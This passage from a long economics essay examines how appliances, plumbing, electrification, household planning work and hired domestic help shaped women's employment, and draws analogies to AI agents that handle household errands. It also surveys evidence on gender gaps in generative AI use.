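| Nothing | 0% |
| Only the pay gap narrows | 10% |
| Only appliances arrive | 28% |
| Both | 51% |

The separate effects of the two changes would add up to 38 points. The other 13 arise because each change increases the effect of the other. Cutting housework from 58 hours to 18 lets a wife respond to a better wage, which she could hardly do before. If women's pay goes from 45 to 65 percent of men's, the share of wives with jobs rises from 0 to 20 percent without appliances and from 22 to 61 percent with them.

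In the model, appliances alone bring 40 percent of wives into paid work in 1980, but this share later settles at 28 percent.

### What the result depends on

Greenwood and colleagues set housework in their model to fall from 58 hours to 18, based on Lebergott's mistaken estimate. Ramey's corrected figures for housewives are 58 hours in 1900 and 43.5 in 1975. With those figures, a couple with appliances would have 140.5 hours of free time if the wife stayed at home, and a job would take up 28 percent of it. Appliances would still make the job easier to accept, but by less than half as much as in the model.

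By the same calculation, an AI agent that saved the couple three hours a week would reduce the job's share of their free time by less than one percentage point. An agent is therefore unlikely to get many people into full-time work just by saving them time. It might help more by doing errands during office hours, since some people lose pay or risk their jobs if they spend the morning on the phone to a benefits office.

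Two other assumptions have drawn attention. The first is that the wife must work 40 hours or not at all, so a small change in her circumstances can add a full-time worker to the labor force. The second is that machines and labor combine in fixed proportions, so extra hours of housework achieve nothing without extra machines.

Greenwood and colleagues reply that the second assumption is harmless. Couples in the main model choose between only two packages, old machines with 58 hours of housework or new machines with 18, so any formula that gives the same output for those two packages would give the same result. That is correct, but it means the result depends on which packages the model offers. No couple in the model can buy the new machines, keep doing 58 hours of housework and have a much cleaner home, although many real families seem to have done something close to that.

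Greenwood and colleagues also built a second version of their model, in which couples can choose any amount of machinery, housework and paid work. Appliances still account for about half of the rise in women's paid work. But they prove that cheaper machines increase women's paid work in this version only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and housework is above 1, the same condition as in Ramey's model.

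Greenwood and colleagues chose an elasticity of about 1.5, between two published estimates of 1.23 and 2.45. Those estimates come from business-cycle fluctuations, and the researchers warn that data on long-run trends would be better. Ramey's rough estimate of 0.8, which does use a century of data, would reverse the result, so the theory doesn't establish even the direction of the effect.

Jones, Manuelli and McGrattan raise a related objection, which Miller (2025) explains in *Trade in Appliances and the Supply of Women's Labor*. A woman with a more efficient kitchen may use it to cook better dinners. Whether she takes a job instead depends on how willing the family is to replace homemade things with bought ones. If home-cooked and restaurant meals are nearly interchangeable to the family, a better kitchen is a reason to eat at home more often. Jones and colleagues think women's rising pay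 explains the growth in their paid work better than household technology does.

In Greenwood and colleagues' model, an equal percentage rise in men's and women's pay has no effect on how many wives work. A higher wage makes a job more attractive to a wife, but her husband's higher wage makes it easier for her to stay at home, and the model's assumptions about tastes make the two effects cancel exactly. Those assumptions rule out general wage growth as an explanation from the start. Real pay for women with full-time jobs rose about fivefold from 1890. If the first effect was even slightly stronger than the second, wage growth would explain some of the rise in wives' employment that the model attributes to appliances.

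### Plumbing, refrigerators and dryers

Cardia tested the theory by comparing more than 3,000 American counties in 1940 and 1950. During that decade, the share of homes with a modern refrigerator rose from 44 to 80 percent, and the share with their own bath or shower from 59 to 72 percent. A bath saves no housework, but a home that had one usually had modern plumbing throughout.

A working wife may be the reason a family can afford a refrigerator, so simply comparing counties could get cause and effect backward. Cardia therefore used only the part of the growth in refrigerators and plumbing that earlier conditions predicted. For plumbing, these conditions included how urban the county was in 1930, since cities had built water mains and sewers. For refrigerators, they included how many homes had a radio in 1940.

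More women joined the labor force where plumbing spread faster. Families without piped water had no alternative but to carry it. Outside the South, refrigerators made no detectable difference, perhaps because families could manage with an icebox, daily milk deliveries and a nearby shop.

This result is uncertain because counties that were already urban in 1930 may also have gained more office jobs in the 1940s, regardless of their plumbing. Cardia ran statistical checks for such problems, but these can't rule them out. If the result is right, a machine does most for women's employment when it removes a heavy job that has no easy alternative. An agent that spends three hours on hold with an insurance company is closer to piped water, while one that compares flight prices is more like the refrigerator, since websites already do that fairly well.

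The evidence that appliances drew women into paid work is stronger for the 1960s. Coen-Pirani, León and Lugauer used the 1960 and 1970 US censuses in *The Effect of Household Appliances on Female Labor Force Participation* (2010). A wife might have bought a dryer because she already had a job, so the researchers predicted each wife's ownership of an appliance from how common it was among single women in her state. They attribute about 40 percent of the decade's rise in married women's labor force participation to appliances in one version of the paper, and about a third in another.

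The University of Notre Dame's *Increase in number of working women due to appliance ownership* reports that the share of married women who worked rose from 33 to 43 percent, while the share of households with a washer, dryer and freezer rose from 11 to 28 percent. These figures imply that about one more wife took a job for every five households that acquired the machines. Single women were no more likely to work in 1970 than in 1960, which counts against the idea that states with many dryers simply had more jobs for women. But those states may also have become more accepting of working wives.

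Lugauer doubts that the machines shortened housework. He compares them to cars and planes, which led people to travel farther instead of spending less time traveling. If he is right, the wives' hours of paid work must have come out of their free time. Machines could still have helped by changing when housework was done. A dryer works at night and in the rain, and a freezer lets a family shop once a week, so a woman who is out all day can fit the housework around her job. Agents also let people fit tasks around their jobs.

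*Assessing the "Engines of Liberation"* (Cavalcanti and Tavares 2008) compared countries instead of households. It found that women's participation in paid work in rich countries rose more when appliances became cheaper relative to other goods. It attributed 10 to 15 percent of the rise in Britain between 1975 and 1999 to cheaper appliances. To check whether cheaper appliances raised participation or the reverse, it used changes in the overall price of manufactured goods and in countries' terms of trade. These are imperfect checks, because cheap imports can also close factories, and a wife may look for work when her husband loses his job.

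### Electricity changed workplaces too

Electrification offers another test, because families can't choose when the power line arrives. Taryn Dinkelman's 2011 study of rural South Africa used the fact that flatter places tended to get electricity first, because steep land costs more to wire. Women's employment rose by about nine percentage points within five years. Miller notes that cooking with electricity rose by almost exactly as much as cooking with wood fell, and that newly connected households bought more appliances. This suggests electricity helped by shortening chores, although it can also help women start small businesses at home.

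In contrast, two studies of India's national electrification program that Miller cites found no significant increase in women's work. In one of them, households had not changed how they cooked, so electricity did little for women who still had to gather firewood.

In the United States, electricity may have increased women's paid work more through its effects on workplaces than through its effects on homes. Vidart, who studied electrification between 1880 and 1960, argues that it created more jobs for skilled women, which gave girls a reason to stay in school. In her model, this accounts for about a quarter of the rise in women's participation. Her model fits the diaries better than Greenwood and colleagues' model because it doesn't depend on a large fall in housework.

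Studies of AI agents will have the same difficulty. The models that fill in a household's forms are also changing what employers want, so a rise or fall in employment among people with agents may have little to do with the time they save at home.

### Cheaper appliances in Peru

In Peru, the share of women aged 25 to 50 in the labor force rose from 36 percent in 1993 to 58 percent in 2017, while the men's share stayed at about 90 percent. Medina and colleagues ask how much of that increase came from imported refrigerators and washing machines, whose prices fell by about 75 percent relative to income.

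By 2017, women's participation had risen by about 17 percentage points more in districts where every home had electricity and running water in 1993 than in districts where none did. The difference was about 20 points for married women and 7 for single women, as one would expect if the cause was less housework. There was no effect for women aged 50 to 65, perhaps because they had fewer working years left to benefit from a machine.

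However, men's participation also rose by about 8 points more in the connected districts, even though men did little housework. Those districts were probably gaining jobs for other reasons, which could also explain much of the difference among women.

Medina and colleagues then estimated that getting an appliance because of the lower price raised a woman's chance of being in the labor force by 59 percentage points. That is surprisingly large, given that in a 2010 survey, 65 percent of women with both a refrigerator and a washing machine were in the labor force, compared with 60 percent of other women. The estimate applies only to households that bought because prices fell, which may have had the most to gain, but it probably also includes the effects of some of the connected districts' other advantages.

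To estimate the national effect, Medina and colleagues built a model similar to Greenwood and colleagues' and calibrated it to the 59-point estimate. In this model, the fall in appliance prices raises ownership by 10 percentage points and women's labor force participation by 4. Four points would be nearly a fifth of the actual 22-point rise, but they put the contribution at about a tenth, apparently because the model covers only couples with electricity or running water, who were about half of the population.

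The true effect could be smaller, because the model assumes that families can't replace homemade things with bought ones at all, which is the most favorable answer to Jones and colleagues' objection. It could also be larger, because the model leaves out homes that gained electricity or water after 1993 and produces only about a quarter of the increase in ownership that the district data imply.

Miller's comparison of more than 100 developing countries from 2000 to 2019 also finds a positive effect. A 1 percent rise in appliance imports per person goes with a rise of about 0.04 percentage points in women's participation, so doubling imports would add nearly 3 points. The estimate is only marginally significant, and it is considerably smaller under a different statistical method.

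| | Women covered | Share of the rise in participation due to appliances |
|---|---|---|
| Greenwood and colleagues | US wives, 1900–1980 | about 55% |
| Coen-Pirani and colleagues | US wives, 1960–1970 | about 33–40% |
| Cavalcanti and Tavares | British women, 1975–1999 | 10–15% |
| Medina and colleagues | Peruvian women, 1993–2017 | about 10% |

The highest figure depends on a fall in housework that never happened. The two lowest come from studies that used actual appliance prices, though they cover different countries and later decades. Appliances probably helped women into paid work, but they look like a contributing cause and far from the main one.

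### Why the pay gap widened

In the Peruvian model, cheaper appliances also widen the pay gap between men and women by about 3 percentage points. More women look for work, and employers treat men and women as imperfect substitutes, so they will take on the extra women only at lower pay. In the model,

women's pay ÷ men's pay = *c* × (men's hours ÷ women's hours)^(1/σ)

where *c* is a constant and σ measures how easily employers can replace men with women. Medina and colleagues set σ at 2. Women's total hours of paid work rise by about 12 percent and men's stay the same, so women's relative pay falls by about 5.5 percent. If women had earned 58 percent as much as men, they would now earn about 55 percent. If employers regarded men and women as interchangeable, σ would be infinite and the gap would not change.

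A family that buys a refrigerator and gains a second income is still better off. Women who already had jobs lose out because they face more competition at work, and those whose homes still lack appliances lose most because they also get no help with the housework. Dinkelman's South African study found a similar pattern, with women's wages falling after electrification.

Agents are less likely to widen the gap between men and women in this way, because they can save time for both. But they could widen the gap between people who have good agents and people who don't. If agents let their owners take on more paid work, people without agents will compete with those owners for the same jobs.

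### Other reasons wives went to work

The pay gap is a poor explanation on its own, because it hardly changed between 1955 and 1980, when women were entering the labor force quickly. Better jobs are a more promising explanation. Employers wanted more and more clerks from the turn of the century, and office work was cleaner, safer and better paid than most of what women had done before. Economic growth also shifted work in general from physical strength toward mental skill, and Greenwood and colleagues accept this shift as another possible cause.

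Many employers would not hire married women, however much time appliances saved them. Cardia cites a 1931 survey in which 77 percent of cities said they didn't hire married women as teachers, and 63 percent dismissed teachers who married. As employers dropped these rules and more wives worked, having a job became more respectable, which made it easier for other wives to take one. Cardia concludes that demand for office workers and changing norms did more than better plumbing to bring women into clerical jobs.

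The contraceptive pill came too late to explain the early increase. It went on sale in the United States in 1960, after more than half of the rise since 1900 had happened. It fits the later decades better, especially the growing number of women in law and medicine, because a woman who could postpone having children could risk years of training.

Infant formula arrived earlier, and Stefania Albanesi and Claudia Olivetti argue that it and safer childbirth were essential to the rise in married women's paid work. Formula let someone else feed the baby, and safer childbirth left fewer mothers with lasting injuries. The diaries of the 1920s make this argument plausible, since a baby changed a housewife's hours far more than electricity and plumbing did. Reducing the work of looking after a baby, or the number of babies, could therefore free far more time than a vacuum cleaner.

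These causes also reinforced one another. Time saved on housework did little to get a woman into paid work if nobody would hire her, and a job offer didn't help much if only she could feed her baby. This is a good reason to distrust any neat division of the increase among these causes, including the 28 and 10 points in Greenwood and colleagues' model. It also suggests that agents will help people into work mainly where suitable jobs and affordable childcare already exist.

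### Which women gained

Greenwood and colleagues' model implies that appliances made a family at the 10th percentile of income in 1980 as well off as one at the 90th percentile in 1900. This estimate again depends on the 40 hours of housework that the appliances supposedly saved, so it greatly overstates how much poor families gained.

Cardia's argument about who gained is more believable. Families with servants in 1940 were mostly well-off or had a wife in a professional job. When they bought machines, these largely replaced the servant's work, so the wife gained little time. Women who had always done their own washing gained more. Job patterns fit this argument, since professional jobs did not grow faster relative to other jobs in the counties where household technology improved most, but better plumbing was associated with more women in clerical work. The typical woman who gained may have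 had enough schooling for an office job but too little money for a maid.

Southern and rural women had to wait longer. In 1950, 72 percent of American homes had their own bath or shower, compared with 52 percent in the South and 43 percent in the less urban counties. A woman in either area might well have had a refrigerator before a bathroom.

The idea that machines freed women to take paid work fits Black women least well. They had long been more likely than white women to have jobs, and in 1940 more than half of the Black women in the labor force were servants. Many kept house for a white family by day and then did their own housework without running water. Low family incomes had made paid work necessary for Black women in the South, although Greenwood and colleagues write that it "simply is not feasible" for women to enter the labor market when the burden of housework is great.

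Black women also had the most to lose if machines replaced servants. The number of domestic workers fell by 32 percent between 1940 and 1950, as refrigerators and modern plumbing were spreading. But Bailey and Collins found that service workers' relative pay rose in the same decade, so most of the women who left probably moved to better jobs that the war opened up.

That was lucky timing. If AI agents reduce the demand for bookkeepers, travel agents and personal assistants, those workers will do as well only if other employers are hiring.

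## Household planning work and who would hand it to an agent

Household planning work is the mental part of running a home, such as remembering that a child has a soccer match on Saturday and will need a clean shirt. A washing machine can't help with remembering the match, but an agent that reads the family's email and calendar might. In most couples the woman does more of this planning, so she has more to gain from an agent that can do it, unless managing the agent becomes another job for her.

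### Four steps

*The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor* (Daminger, 2019) divides planning work into anticipating a need, identifying options, deciding and monitoring the result. Daminger illustrates these steps in a Behavioral Scientist article about the research, *How Couples Share “Cognitive Labor” and Why it Matters*, with the example of Chelsea, whose toddler was waking earlier each morning. Chelsea foresaw that she would soon be short of sleep (anticipating). She asked friends on Facebook for advice, learned about clocks that turn green when a child may get up, and compared the models on sale (identifying). She bought one (deciding) and watched whether her son stayed in bed longer (monitoring).

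The study covered 35 married couples, all with college degrees and young children. Each person wrote down every decision they made in 24 hours, except those for their paid work, and then discussed the list in an interview. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, the couples lived in the Boston area, and Daminger interviewed partners separately so that they would speak frankly.

In 26 of the 32 different-sex couples, the woman did more of the planning. Women usually took the lead in anticipating and monitoring. Couples more often split or shared the work of identifying options, and they made most decisions together. Both parents could explain their choice of daycare center, but in nearly all cases the woman had started the search, drawn up a shortlist and invited her husband to tour the finalists.

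Deciding is also the least burdensome step. A couple can put off a big decision until a quiet evening, and taking part in it is the best way to get the outcome one wants. Anticipating can interrupt a meeting or a night's sleep, and it gives a person less influence over the outcome.

These were prosperous couples, most of them white or Asian. *Thinking Gender* (Daminger, 2022) draws on interviews with 76 different-sex couples from a wider range of classes and finds the same pattern in each class. In about a fifth of the couples, the man did more of the planning or the two shared it roughly equally. Many more couples shared the physical chores equally. Couples tended to attribute the imbalance to personality, but Daminger argues that planning is a learned skill that men and women use in different settings.

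### Why machines left it alone and diaries miss it

Someone has to decide what needs doing before a household machine can do it. A refrigerator lets a family shop less often, but someone still has to know what is in it. Machines also create some planning work. The couples Daminger studied wrote about decisions such as which dishwasher to buy and when the car needed an oil change.

Time diaries miss much of this work because it takes seconds at a time and people do it while doing something else. *Managing the Household is a Stressor for Mothers But Not Fathers*, from the Council on Contemporary Families, gives the example of remembering that Little League sign-ups are in the last week of March and that cleats usually go on sale a week before the season starts. A parent who remembers this on the way to work would record the time as commuting. People may not even notice the work. Couples in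 Daminger's study found it especially hard to notice tasks such as keeping an eye on the children's nails and buying winter clothes before the weather turned.

The usual estimates of housework therefore understate how much more women do than men. The size of the error is unclear, because a log of decisions shows who does the planning better than it shows how long the planning takes. An agent that took over all of a mother's work of anticipating household needs might barely change her time diary, even if she valued that help more than any of her appliances.

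### Arranging a child's summer

Suppose that a school closes for ten weeks, both parents work, and their seven-year-old needs somewhere to go.

| Step | What an agent could do | What someone must tell it | What a parent still checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipating | Read the school calendar and raise the subject in January | That the grandmother who helped last August has moved away | Whether it has missed anything |
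| Identifying options | List camps with places, hours, prices and travel times | The budget, the child's nut allergy and fear of deep water | Prices and safety rules on the camps' own sites |
| Deciding | Find combinations of camps that cover all ten weeks | What each parent cares about most | The choice itself |
| Monitoring | Pay deposits, send forms, watch waiting lists and refund deadlines | Which changes need a parent's attention | Whether the child is happy there |

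Identifying options suits an agent best. The work is mostly online, and a parent can check a shortlist of five camps much faster than they can compile one. Planning a move or choosing a phone contract would be similar.

Anticipating needs is harder to hand over, because when the agent misses one, the parent has nothing to check. A parent can spot a wrong price in the agent's list of camps, but if the agent never mentions that the popular camps fill up in February, nobody finds out until March. A parent who keeps all the deadlines in mind to check the agent's reminders saves no effort. Until the agent is reliable enough for the parent to stop thinking about the deadlines, its reminders are only a backup.

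Behavioral Scientist suggests that the institutions parents deal with could send timely reminders to choose a camp or book a check-up. This would be simpler than using an agent and would also help families who don't have one.

Much of what the agent needs to know isn't written down. The mother knows that the grandmother has moved and that last year's camp left her son in tears, but she may not think to mention either. Current models are weak in this area. In OpenAI's tests, they did much worse when they had to find facts in a user's past conversations. *If robots steal our jobs, will they also take out our trash?* (Hertog and Hollis, 2022) points out that good automated housework requires a lot of private data about the household. Here, the data include a child's medical history and the weeks when the house will be empty.

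### A smaller load or a new job as supervisor?

In an invented but plausible example, arranging the summer takes the mother ten hours: one to anticipate what the family needs, five to research camps, one to decide and three to monitor the arrangements. The father spends an hour on research and an hour on the decision. If an agent takes over the research, someone still has to spend an hour and a half briefing it and checking its list of camps.

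| | Mother's hours | Father's hours | Mother's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| Agent does the research, mother briefs and checks it | 6.5 | 1 | 87% |
| Agent does the research, father briefs and checks it | 5 | 2.5 | 67% |
| Agent also anticipates and does most of the monitoring, mother briefs and checks it | 3.5 | 1 | 78% |

The mother gains in every case, but her share of the work rises in the second row because, of the steps that come before a decision, the agent has taken over the one couples are most likely to share. In the last row, she spends two and a half of her three and a half hours briefing and checking the agent, so she has become its supervisor even though her workload is about a third of what it was.

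Supervising the agent could also take up all the time it saves. An agent can find 20 camps as easily as five, and a conscientious parent might look at them all. At 15 minutes each, that would take five hours, as long as the mother had spent doing the research herself. Something similar may have happened with cleaning, when standards rose as the work got easier.

Hertog and Hollis describe a less encouraging precedent from Japanese homes for the elderly, where care robots gave human carers more tasks, made parts of their work less skilled and raised costs. The comparison with an agent that books summer camps is loose, because those robots did physical work for paid staff. But the staff had to fit their work around the machines, and parents might have to fit their day around an agent that keeps asking them questions.

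The split between the parents depends more on who briefs the agent than on how good the agent is. In the table, the mother's share falls to 67 percent if the father does the briefing, but only to 78 percent if the agent is much better. A personal agent makes it awkward to share the briefing, because it works for one person and uses that person's accounts. If the school emails only the mother about the sports day, the father's agent won't have that information. OpenAI doesn't let subscribers share a login, so parents who both want to give instructions would need two subscriptions, and the two agents would have to exchange information.

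Studies of AI in family life suggest that families want help with planning. In *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025), parents and children imagined an agent as a household manager that would filter messages, keep the family's schedule and organize chores. They also imagined it as a tutor and a family therapist.

Mothers can still end up planning homework even when several adults help with it. *Division of Labor and Collaboration Between Parents in Family Education* (2026) found that mothers did the core work of planning, monitoring and adapting their children's lessons at home, and that designers of AI tools rarely consider this work. *A Human-Centred AI System for Multi-Actor Planning and Collaboration in Family Learning* (2026) draws on interviews with 12 caregivers in seven families. In five of the families, more than one adult helped with schoolwork, often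 including a grandmother, but they barely coordinated. All 12 caregivers worried that children would rely too much on AI, so they limited and supervised its use, which gave them some extra work.

### Do women use AI less than men?

Women, who do most of the planning, have been slower to take up AI. Otis, Cranney and colleagues, in *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI*, combined 18 studies of more than 140,000 people and found that women used generative AI less than men almost everywhere. According to eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*, the researchers tested the effect of equal access in Kenya and found that the gap remained.

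Ethier (2026), in *Harvard Research*, describes an update that covers 76 sources and more than 100 countries. In studies that report both figures, 47.8 percent of men and 39.3 percent of women use generative AI, so men are 22 percent more likely to use it. The gap has narrowed over the years but has stayed at around 16 percent since early 2025.

On ChatGPT, the gender gap seems to have closed. OpenAI estimated that as many as 80 percent of users were male in the first few weeks after ChatGPT's release, according to Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025). Fortune (2026) reports that the share of users with typically feminine names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent by July 2025. These users still accounted for most use in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), although men's names were far more common in some countries, including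 Pakistan and Mali. OpenAI guesses gender from names and leaves out those it can't classify, so the trend is more reliable than the exact shares.

In the United States, 39 percent of men and 28 percent of women had used a chatbot in 2024. By February 2026 the gap had nearly closed, but Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) shows that men still use chatbots more often and use more of them.

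| US adults, February 2026 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Ever use a chatbot | 50% | 47% |
| Use one every day | 27% | 20% |
| Use ChatGPT | 44% | 44% |
| Use Meta AI | 13% | 15% |
| Use Gemini | 29% | 20% |
| Use Copilot | 22% | 13% |
| Use Claude | 9% | 4% |
| Say chatbots help their productivity | 35% | 25% |
| Are very or extremely confident using chatbots | 22% | 15% |

Work may explain part of this. In a March 2026 survey of 1,015 American adults, Lean In's *New research* found that 37 percent of men and 30 percent of women had managers who encouraged them to use AI. But jobs are unlikely to explain all of it. In Germany, women still used AI 8 percent less after researchers allowed for age, education, income, occupation, skills and attitudes, according to the European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

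Women are also more wary of AI. In the Pew survey, a third of women expected AI to affect them badly over the next 20 years and 17 percent expected it to affect them well, while men were about evenly divided. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) used concerns about mental health, the climate, privacy and jobs to predict how often people used AI in their personal lives. These concerns were better predictors for women than for men in every age group. People who use AI a lot may come to worry less, so this doesn't show that worry keeps women away. If worry does keep them away, agents could widen the gap again, because they need far more private information than a chatbot does.

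### Who has handed work to an agent

Data on men's and women's use of agents are scarce. The best figures on gender cover ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) leaves out Codex, the company's agent for programming and office work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 1 percent of active users on personal plans had used Codex in the four weeks to mid-June 2026. Software developers were a large share of those Codex users, and most developers are men.

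Ethier reports that the gap in time spent on AI tools is wider for the most advanced products. Early agent users have therefore probably been mostly men, although this is an inference from related evidence that predates OpenAI's launch of dots.

An AI assistant on a shopping site attracted a very different group. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) found that women were more likely than men to use it, that use rose with age, and that the site's most loyal customers used it most. The assistant chats with shoppers rather than running their errands, but the findings suggest that women may take up household agents quickly if these are built into services they already use for household work, and that the users of coding tools are a poor guide to who will want household agents.

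If men get agents first, fathers may or may not take on more of the planning. A father with an agent might take on the camp search because the agent makes it easy. Or he might use the agent for his own work while the mother goes on planning the summer without one.

### What experts expected in 2021

*The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first numerical forecast of how far AI could automate unpaid housework and care. Between September 2020 and June 2021, researchers at Oxford and at Ochanomizu University in Tokyo asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan what share of the time people spent on each of 17 tasks could be automated within five and ten years. The experts answered alone, then read one another's anonymous estimates and reasons, and could then revise their own.

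| Share of time that AI could save | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Using services | 37% | 52% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Teaching a child | 27% | 40% |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 27% | 39% |

The five years covered by the forecasts have now passed. Americans spent about as long on home production in 2025 as in 2005, so AI has not cut that time by a quarter for them. But the experts were estimating what technology could do, and families may not have bought it. Their ranking of tasks seems more accurate than their percentages, since shopping and dealing with services are among the first household tasks that agents have taken on.

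Planning isn't among the 17 tasks. An agent could cut a family's grocery shopping time by 59 percent, but someone would still have to plan the meals.

The experts gave lower estimates for care than for housework, at 28 percent within ten years compared with 44. Their reasons were mostly social, even though the researchers had asked them to consider only technical feasibility. They doubted that people would accept machines looking after children and worried about privacy and children's development. These objections apply much less to an agent that only finds a summer camp, which is one reason planning might be easier to hand over than care.

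Male and female experts gave similar answers overall, but they differed within each country. The British men estimated that 46 percent of the time could be automated within ten years, compared with 38 percent for the British women. In Japan, the men estimated 35 percent and the women 37.5 percent. The Japanese gap is much smaller than the spread between individual experts, whose average estimates ranged from 9 to 72 percent.

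Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that the male Japanese experts saw little demand for household automation because men in Japan do so little housework. Working-age men there spend 18 percent as much time on it as women do, compared with 56 percent in Britain. The male experts argued that few people would want such technology at its likely price, while one of the female experts pointed out that Japanese households already pay extra for the best vacuum cleaners and rice cookers.

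Japanese families' purchases give her some support. In a study that Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite, households were more likely to have a dishwasher when the woman earned more, but the man's income made no such difference. For air conditioners, computers and phones, it didn't matter which of them earned the money. An agent that plans the family's summer may sell more like a dishwasher than a phone. If so, the families most likely to have one will be those where the person who does the planning has money of her own.

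## Hired cleaning and care: who buys time and who sells it

An agent might plan the week's cleaning, but a person still has to do it. Hired help has never spread the way machines did, and most households go without it even where it is unusually cheap. The Belgian state pays about 70 percent of the cost of a cleaner, yet only about a quarter of households use the scheme (Lens, Marx and colleagues, *Can we steer clear of precariousness in domestic service work?*, 2021). In Singapore, one household in five has a domestic worker from abroad (Cortés, *Immigration, Household Production, and Native Women's Labor Market Outcomes*, 2023). By comparison, 99 percent of the poorest American homes have a refrigerator.

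### Who buys help and who provides it

Most users of the Belgian scheme have fairly high incomes, and 65 percent have a higher-education degree. The typical customers are couples in which both partners work full-time, though people over 65 are a growing group. In Hong Kong, about 60 percent of households with a college-educated mother have a live-in foreign domestic worker. In France, employers and social funds help pay for household services through prepaid vouchers. About 750,000 people benefit, and 71 percent of the vouchers go toward childcare, according to the industry group EFSI's *Unlocking the potential of Social Vouchers to develop PHS in Europe* (2026).

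At least 75.6 million people do this work, or about one in 25 employed people, according to Global Issues' *Domestic workers among hardest hit by COVID crisis, says UN labour agency* (2021). Three-quarters of them are women. The International Labour Organization, which made the count, estimates that a third of employed women in the Arab States are domestic workers, compared with 11 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean and under 2 percent in Europe and Central Asia (ILO 2021).

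In rich countries, domestic workers earn 53 percent as much as other employees on average, according to WIEGO's *Domestic workers worldwide 5 key facts*. Shorter hours may explain part of the gap, since about half work less than 35 hours a week. Around 80 percent of domestic workers worldwide are informal, which usually means they have no contract, sick pay or pension. Only 6 percent have the full range of social protection and about half have none, according to Disability Insider's *Only six per cent of domestic workers have comprehensive social protection* (2022).

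In 2011 the ILO adopted Convention 189, an international standard for domestic workers' rights. The International Domestic Workers Federation's *114th International Labour Conference* (2026) lists violence, child labor and exclusion from labor laws among the problems these workers still face.

### Why care does not get cheaper

Suppose a refrigerator takes 20 hours of work to make, bathing an elderly parent takes half an hour, and everyone earns $20 an hour. Ignoring materials, the refrigerator costs $400 and the bath costs $10. Factories then learn to make a refrigerator in 10 hours, and all wages double. The refrigerator still costs $400, but the bath now costs $20. The carer works no faster than before, but she would leave for a factory if her pay didn't keep up.

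Economists call this the cost disease. As with servants, a family can afford as much care as before only if its pay rises as fast as the carer's.

The sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen concluded that jobs in such services would probably stagnate "unless wages slide downwards" (quoted in Marx and Vandelannoote, *Matthew Runs Amok*, 2014). In other words, hired help can spread if the helpers become poorer relative to their customers.

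Daycare partly avoids the problem by sharing one worker among several children. If a carer costs $25 an hour and looks after five toddlers, each family pays $5 an hour. But a daycare center can't keep lowering the price by adding children per carer, since each child in a group of ten would get half as much attention.

### Who gains from a $25 cleaner

In Cortés's model, a well-paid woman keeps doing housework until the last hour of it achieves only as much as an hour's pay would buy:

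housework done in the last hour = *w* ÷ *p*

Here *w* is her hourly wage and *p* is the price of an hour of hired work. If a cleaner charges $25 an hour, someone earning $100 an hour can buy four hours of cleaning with an hour's pay. She should do a job herself only if she gets as much done in one hour as the cleaner would in four. Someone earning $20 an hour can buy only 48 minutes of cleaning with an hour's pay, so she gains from hiring only if the cleaner is more than 25% faster than she is.

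Both have to pay the cleaner from after-tax income, which makes hiring less attractive. The next table assumes that the first keeps $60 of each $100, the second keeps $16 of each $20, and the cleaner works as fast as they do.

| | Earns $100 an hour | Earns $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed to pay for one hour of cleaning | 25 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Gain from hiring the cleaner and working for that hour | $35 | −$9 |
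| The same, if the state pays 71 percent of the price | $53 | $9 |

Many salaried people can't work an extra hour for more pay whenever they like, so they hire a cleaner for the free time. The high earner still gets a good deal, an hour off for 25 minutes of work, but the low earner would have to work more than an hour and a half for the same hour.

In Cortés's model, a woman with a rich husband may hire help even if she earns little herself, and spend the time she saves on leisure. Cortés gives the example of Arab countries where few women have paid jobs. One in eight Saudi households has a live-in foreign domestic worker.

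### Did automation bring servants back?

In *Automation and the fall and rise of the servant economy*, Krenz and Strulik (2025) use the gap between high and low pay to explain how American domestic service changed over a century. In their model, high-skilled and low-skilled households can do each domestic task themselves, use a machine or hire a servant.

In the model, better household machines replace servants from 1900 to 1960, while new household tasks keep the balance between housework and paid work almost constant. After 1960, automation in firms raises the pay of high-skilled workers relative to low-skilled ones, and the well-paid start hiring servants again.

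The explanation for the early decline is doubtful, because most of it came before many homes had the machines. The later part of the explanation is more convincing. Krenz and Strulik also studied US metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2020 and found evidence that automation is related to inequality and that inequality increases domestic service.

Immigration is another possible cause of the revival. Immigrants were about 10 percent of American household workers 50 years ago and are about 50 percent now. Cortés thinks the sector would probably be much smaller without them. A city can gain well-paid customers and low-paid workers at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the revival each caused.

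### Immigration and the hours of well-paid women

Cities with more immigrants may also have more jobs, so someone simply comparing cities could mistake the effect of a strong economy for the effect of cheap help. Cortés and Tessada (2011), in *Low-Skilled Immigration and the Labor Supply of Highly Skilled Women*, therefore used the settlement patterns of earlier immigrants to predict where new ones would go.

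Patricia Cortés and José Tessada estimated that low-skilled immigration from 1980 to 2000 led more women in the top quarter of female earners to work long hours. The share working more than 50 hours a week rose by 1.8 percentage points, and the share working more than 60 rose by half a point. Women in the next quarter worked slightly longer, but those below the median did not. The best-paid women also did less housework and spent more on housekeeping. Cortés had earlier estimated that the same immigration lowered the price of services such as childcare, cleaning and gardening by about 10 percent.

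These effects are modest for two decades of immigration, and they went to women who were already doing well. Cortés and Tessada also found that immigration reduced the labor-force participation of women with no more than a high school education by about 1.5 percentage points. But a study of five rich countries found that immigration helped less educated women into work. Cortés suggests that the results differ because that study counted women with some college education but no degree as low-skilled.

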